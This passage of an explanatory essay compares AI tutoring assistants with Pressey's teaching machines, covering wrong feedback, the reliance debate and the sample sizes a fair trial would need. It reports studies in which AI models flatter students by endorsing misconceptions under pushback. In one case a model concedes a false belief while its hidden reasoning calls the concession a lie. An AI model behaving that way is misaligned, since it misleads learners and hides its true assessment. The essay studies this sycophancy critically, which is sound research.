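Users also cannot ask about a misunderstanding they don't know they have. A student who firmly believed a wrong answer would discover the mistake by working through Pressey's question sheet, but would have no reason to raise the point with a chatbot.

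Low use reduces the average effect of an assistant measured across a class. If a tutor raises its users' scores by 0.3 standard deviations, and only a third of the class uses it, the average gain across the class is 0.1 standard deviations.

### Judging an answer and supplying one

Pressey's machine showed only whether an answer was right or wrong, whereas an assistant can also give the correct answer, explain the reasoning and offer a similar problem to try next. Based on reviews of feedback research, this could be an advantage for students who have already tried the problem.

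Judging someone else's answer is a different skill from producing one. *TrussTutor-Bench* (2026) tested 13 models on engineering problems about trusses, which are frameworks of connected bars. The models had to solve problems, confirm correct student work when the student insisted it was wrong, and find planted errors in flawed work. The best solvers were not always the most reliable judges. Solving scores also varied widely, from 64.5 to 95.5 per cent among models released in July 2026 alone, so a trial of one assistant is a poor guide to another.

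*Catching The Correct Answer Trap* (2026) found that when a student reaches the right answer by bad reasoning, a model tends to treat the reasoning as correct too. Pressey's machine could not detect bad reasoning either, but nobody took its signal as approval of the student's method. In preliminary experiments, models detected more of these misconceptions when given reference reasoning like that in teachers' mark schemes.

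Pressey's sheets also contained only questions with one right answer. In her interview with The MIT Press Reader, Watters objects that schools have forced much of education into this form because it is quick to mark, though few things worth understanding can be reduced to a choice among four options. An assistant can comment on an essay, a program or a business plan, which no punchboard could do. The early experimenters could count right answers, but an evaluator cannot do that when people ask an assistant to improve an essay. One alternative is to give people a new task of the same kind, have them do it alone, and have markers score the results without knowing who had used the assistant.

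### Wrong feedback

A teacher set the answers in Pressey's machine, so if she put a fin in the wrong place, every student met the same error, and someone in the class would probably have noticed. An assistant writes new feedback for each student, so its mistakes vary from one student to the next and no teacher can correct them all at once.

Giving the AI the correct answers reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, checked the feedback that GPT-4 gave 70 students at the University of Munich on a mock statistics examination. GPT-4 had the lecturers' correct answers and marking guidelines, but about 7 per cent of its 2,389 messages contained errors, or two to three per student. The researchers counted anything that might confuse a beginner as an error. GPT-4 is also an old model, so a current assistant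 with an answer key should do better.

Students may not notice such errors. In *Developing an LLM-Based Feedback System Grounded in Evidence-Centered Design* (2025), 9 of the 36 feedback messages compared were wrong. Students who received wrong feedback on their physics solutions rated its correctness at 4.0 out of 5, compared with 4.3 among those who received right feedback, a difference that chance could explain. Only two students mentioned an error in their written comments. The sample is too small to show that students cannot tell the difference at all, but most students who received wrong feedback evidently believed it.

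*Beyond Correctness* (2025) cites earlier research that found feedback particularly harmful when it calls a wrong answer right, because students have more trouble detecting that mistake. A student who is told that a right answer is wrong has a reason to check it again.

Complaints from users are therefore a poor measure of accuracy. In the GRE tutoring trial by Northcutt and colleagues, students could press a button to dispute the marking of a practice answer. They disputed 523 of 21,769 mathematics answers (2.4 per cent) and 120 of 23,694 verbal answers (0.5 per cent). Some of those students were surely mistaken, and other students will have accepted wrong marking without complaint.

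AI assistants make more errors when users ask open questions and nobody has supplied an answer key. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about the news. DW, a participating German broadcaster, reports that 45 per cent of the answers had at least one significant issue and 20 per cent had major factual errors. The 20 per cent figure is the better comparison with wrong feedback, since the 45 per cent includes poor sourcing and missing context.

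### Flattering feedback

Pressey's machine responded the same way to everyone who pressed a given key. A language model may shift towards what the user seems to believe, a tendency that researchers call sycophancy. In *Check My Work?* (2025), GPT-4.1-nano, a small model, was up to 15 per cent more accurate when the simulated student mentioned the right answer, and up to 15 per cent less accurate when the student mentioned a wrong one. More capable models shifted less.

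When a student answers before getting help, the AI assistant sees that answer and may be biased towards it, a problem Pressey's machine did not have. One precaution is for the software to determine the correct answer, from a key or by solving the problem, before it passes the student's answer to the model that writes the feedback.

Students can also push back after a correction. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, wrote dialogues in which a simulated student states a misconception and, once corrected, presses the tutor to agree. The student might cite class notes, ask not to hear that the answer is wrong, or defend it with advanced jargon that doesn't apply. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each endorsed or blurred the misconception in about 14 per cent of their replies. GPT-5.2 did so more often after appeals to notes and feelings, and Claude Sonnet 4.5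 after jargon.

The true rate may be higher than 14 per cent. Two AI judges scored the replies, and Kasneci and Kasneci settled the cases where the judges disagreed. They also checked 98 replies that both judges had passed, and overturned 10. If that share held for all the passed replies, the overall rate would be about 23 per cent. They concede that a tutor may have good reasons to soften a correction or follow a course's conventions, and they did not test whether these replies harm learning.

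The problem gets worse when the user persists. In *SPINE*, Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026) had a language model play a user who holds a false belief, never gives it up and brings a new argument each time. The conversations ran for up to 25 turns, counting the opening question. The table shows how often four commercial models ended up asserting the false belief as fact, across 100 questions.

| Model | Within 5 turns (%) | Within 10 turns (%) | Within 25 turns (%) |
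|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 45 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42 | 62 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50 | 76 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 93 | 97 |

For each model, these figures include two to eight questions on which the first reply already lacked the correct position. Few real students would argue for 25 turns, so the first column is the most relevant to a classroom. In one conversation, the simulated user insisted that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. DeepSeek V4 Pro correctly explained that the sensors detect metal, but gave in on the twelfth turn. In reasoning the user could not see, it described agreeing as a lie. Where Tang and colleagues could read the models' reasoning, it still contained the correct position in 50 to 89 per cent of the replies that gave way, so better knowledge alone would not have prevented those failures.

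The best evidence that flattery may do limited damage is Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people various economic decisions, asked which way each person was leaning, and let some discuss the choice with an AI. The AI offered 63 per cent more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than people who had not talked to it. On tasks with correct answers, the conversation raised accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. Of 249 experts who made predictions beforehand, 82 per cent expected the AI to push people further apart.

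Conlon and Schwardmann think users extracted the useful facts and discounted the flattery. This is less reassuring for feedback on an answer. Slanted investment advice still contains facts that the user can weigh, but a student who asks only whether an answer is right and gets a flattering "yes" has no other facts to weigh.

### People who only need the result

Pressey's students were there to learn, but many people who ask an AI assistant for a formula or a translation want only the result. Commentators disagree about whether these people lose anything by not learning to do the task themselves.

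Some argue that such reliance is harmless because people have always used tools and specialists for things they don't care to make themselves, and can spend the time saved on something they value more. Refusing help also means giving up more as assistants improve. Microsoft's (2025) guide for educators distinguishes education from industry, where automation has traditionally been a boost. The distinction is sensible because a working spreadsheet is worth the same to a company whoever wrote it, while a pupil's essay matters mainly for what the pupil learned by writing it.

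The opposing position is that people need the skills they hand over to an assistant in order to check its work. jdweber argues that people who let a tool do their thinking become less able to think unaided, and that students who do so learn that effort is optional. Watters writes that educational technology has by design created dependencies, first bureaucratic and now "cognitive ones". The physics students who believed wrong feedback illustrate the danger, though they were still learning the subject and had no earlier skill to lose.

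The disagreement depends largely on whether a person can check a result without the skill needed to produce it. Someone who asks for a spreadsheet formula can try it on a few rows with known totals, but someone who asks whether two medicines are safe together can't test the answer and needs a pharmacist or equivalent knowledge to catch a mistake.

The case for keeping the skill also depends on how often the assistant is wrong. If it gets 5 answers in 100 wrong, and a skilled user catches four of them while an unskilled user catches one, the skill prevents three errors per 100 answers. If the assistant improves to 1 wrong answer in 100 and both users catch the same shares as before, the skilled user misses 0.2 errors per 100 answers and the unskilled user misses 0.8, so the skill prevents only 0.6. Greater accuracy weakens the case for keeping the skill, except where a single error would do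 serious harm. Users may also check less carefully when errors are rare.

Whether AI use erodes skill is uncertain, because the colonoscopy study found a decline and a decision-making experiment did not. The case for caution is stronger for people who have not yet learned the skill. jdweber proposes that only teachers use AI in the early grades, that older children do their own work before criticising an AI's, and that high-school students use it critically once they have the skills. This plan assumes that students will keep those skills while using AI.

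A profession can also lose a skill without any one member feeling the loss. Eedi's article cites Adam Boxer, a British teacher who doubts that AI will transform schools. He asks who will learn to design curricula well if teachers stop doing it. Pressey's machine needed a teacher who knew the answers, and measuring how often an AI assistant is right requires one too.

### A trial modelled on the early comparisons

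The early classroom experiments suggest a way to test an assistant, partly because of what they failed to control. Researchers would randomly assign people to three groups, all working through the same course questions.

The group with no assistant would have the textbook and, at the end of each session, a sheet of worked answers. Without that sheet, the trial would repeat the Petersons' comparison of feedback with no feedback. The answers-on-request group would have an assistant that answers whatever they ask, as chatbots normally do. The attempt-first group would have the same assistant with the same teacher's key, but it would respond to a question only after the person had committed to an answer. It would then say whether the answer was right and why.

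The most informative comparison is between the two groups with the assistant, because they differ only in the order of events. The other comparisons show whether an ordinary chatbot helps or harms, and whether an expensive tutor works better than a sheet of paper. Some people will get round the rule by typing nonsense, as participants in other experiments have done. The researchers should record this but keep those people in their assigned groups, since students would do the same in a real course.

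All the groups should study for the same fixed time, with extra questions for those who finish early. The trial should run for more than a few sessions. Watters told The MIT Press Reader that the first students to use teaching machines were delighted at first but had tired of them after three weeks. In NEA News' *The Far-Reaching Legacy of the First 'Teaching Machines'* (2021), she says Ohio State students thought Pressey's machine did nothing to relieve the drudgery of tests.

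About six weeks after the last session, everyone would take a supervised test without AI. Most questions should be new and require the same ideas in a different setting. A few repeated questions would show how much of any gain came from recognising old ones. To address the dispute over harmless reliance, a separate part of the test could give people an assistant's worked answers, some with planted errors, and measure how many they find.

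The number of people a study needs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting. An effect of 0.2 standard deviations is about the size of the harm that Bastani and colleagues found from a plain chatbot. With *n* people in each group, the standard error of the difference between the two averages, which measures how much that difference tends to vary by chance, is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. The usual threshold for significance is 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80 per cent chance of passing it (80 per cent power), the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold, or 2.8 in all. Setting 0.2 = 2.8 × √(2/*n*) gives *n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ 0.2² = 392 people in each group.

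Assigning whole classes instead of individual pupils requires many more people. Classmates share a teacher and a timetable, so their scores resemble each other, and each extra pupil in a class adds less information than a pupil from elsewhere. If a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes (a within-class correlation of 0.1), classes of 25 multiply the required sample size by 1 + (25 − 1) × 0.1 = 3.4. Each group then needs about 1,330 people, or 54 classes.

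| Design | People per group |
|---|---|
| Individuals assigned, effect of 0.2 | 392 |
| The same, with a pretest that correlates 0.7 with the final test | 200 |
| The same without a pretest, but a stricter threshold to allow for three comparisons | 524 |
| Individuals assigned, effect of 0.1 | 1,568 |
| Classes of 25 assigned, effect of 0.2 | 1,330 |

Adding a pretest is the easiest improvement, because it accounts for differences people already had. The row for an effect of 0.1 shows what happens when only some of the people offered an assistant use it. Trials much smaller than these can detect only large effects. A trial with 85 people in two groups, as in Barcaui's test after 45 days, has an 80 per cent chance of detecting an effect of about 0.6 and a lower chance of detecting smaller ones.

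Some people will also miss the final test. If a fifth do, each group must start with 490 people instead of 392, and even that is enough only if those who miss the test resemble those who take it. Assigning whole classes to three groups would take 162 classes and about 4,000 pupils, before allowing for dropouts. Assigning students individually would take 1,470, including the allowance for dropouts, and a university could recruit them over several terms of a large introductory course. Each group would have to study in its own supervised room so that nobody could get an answer from a neighbour with a different assistant.
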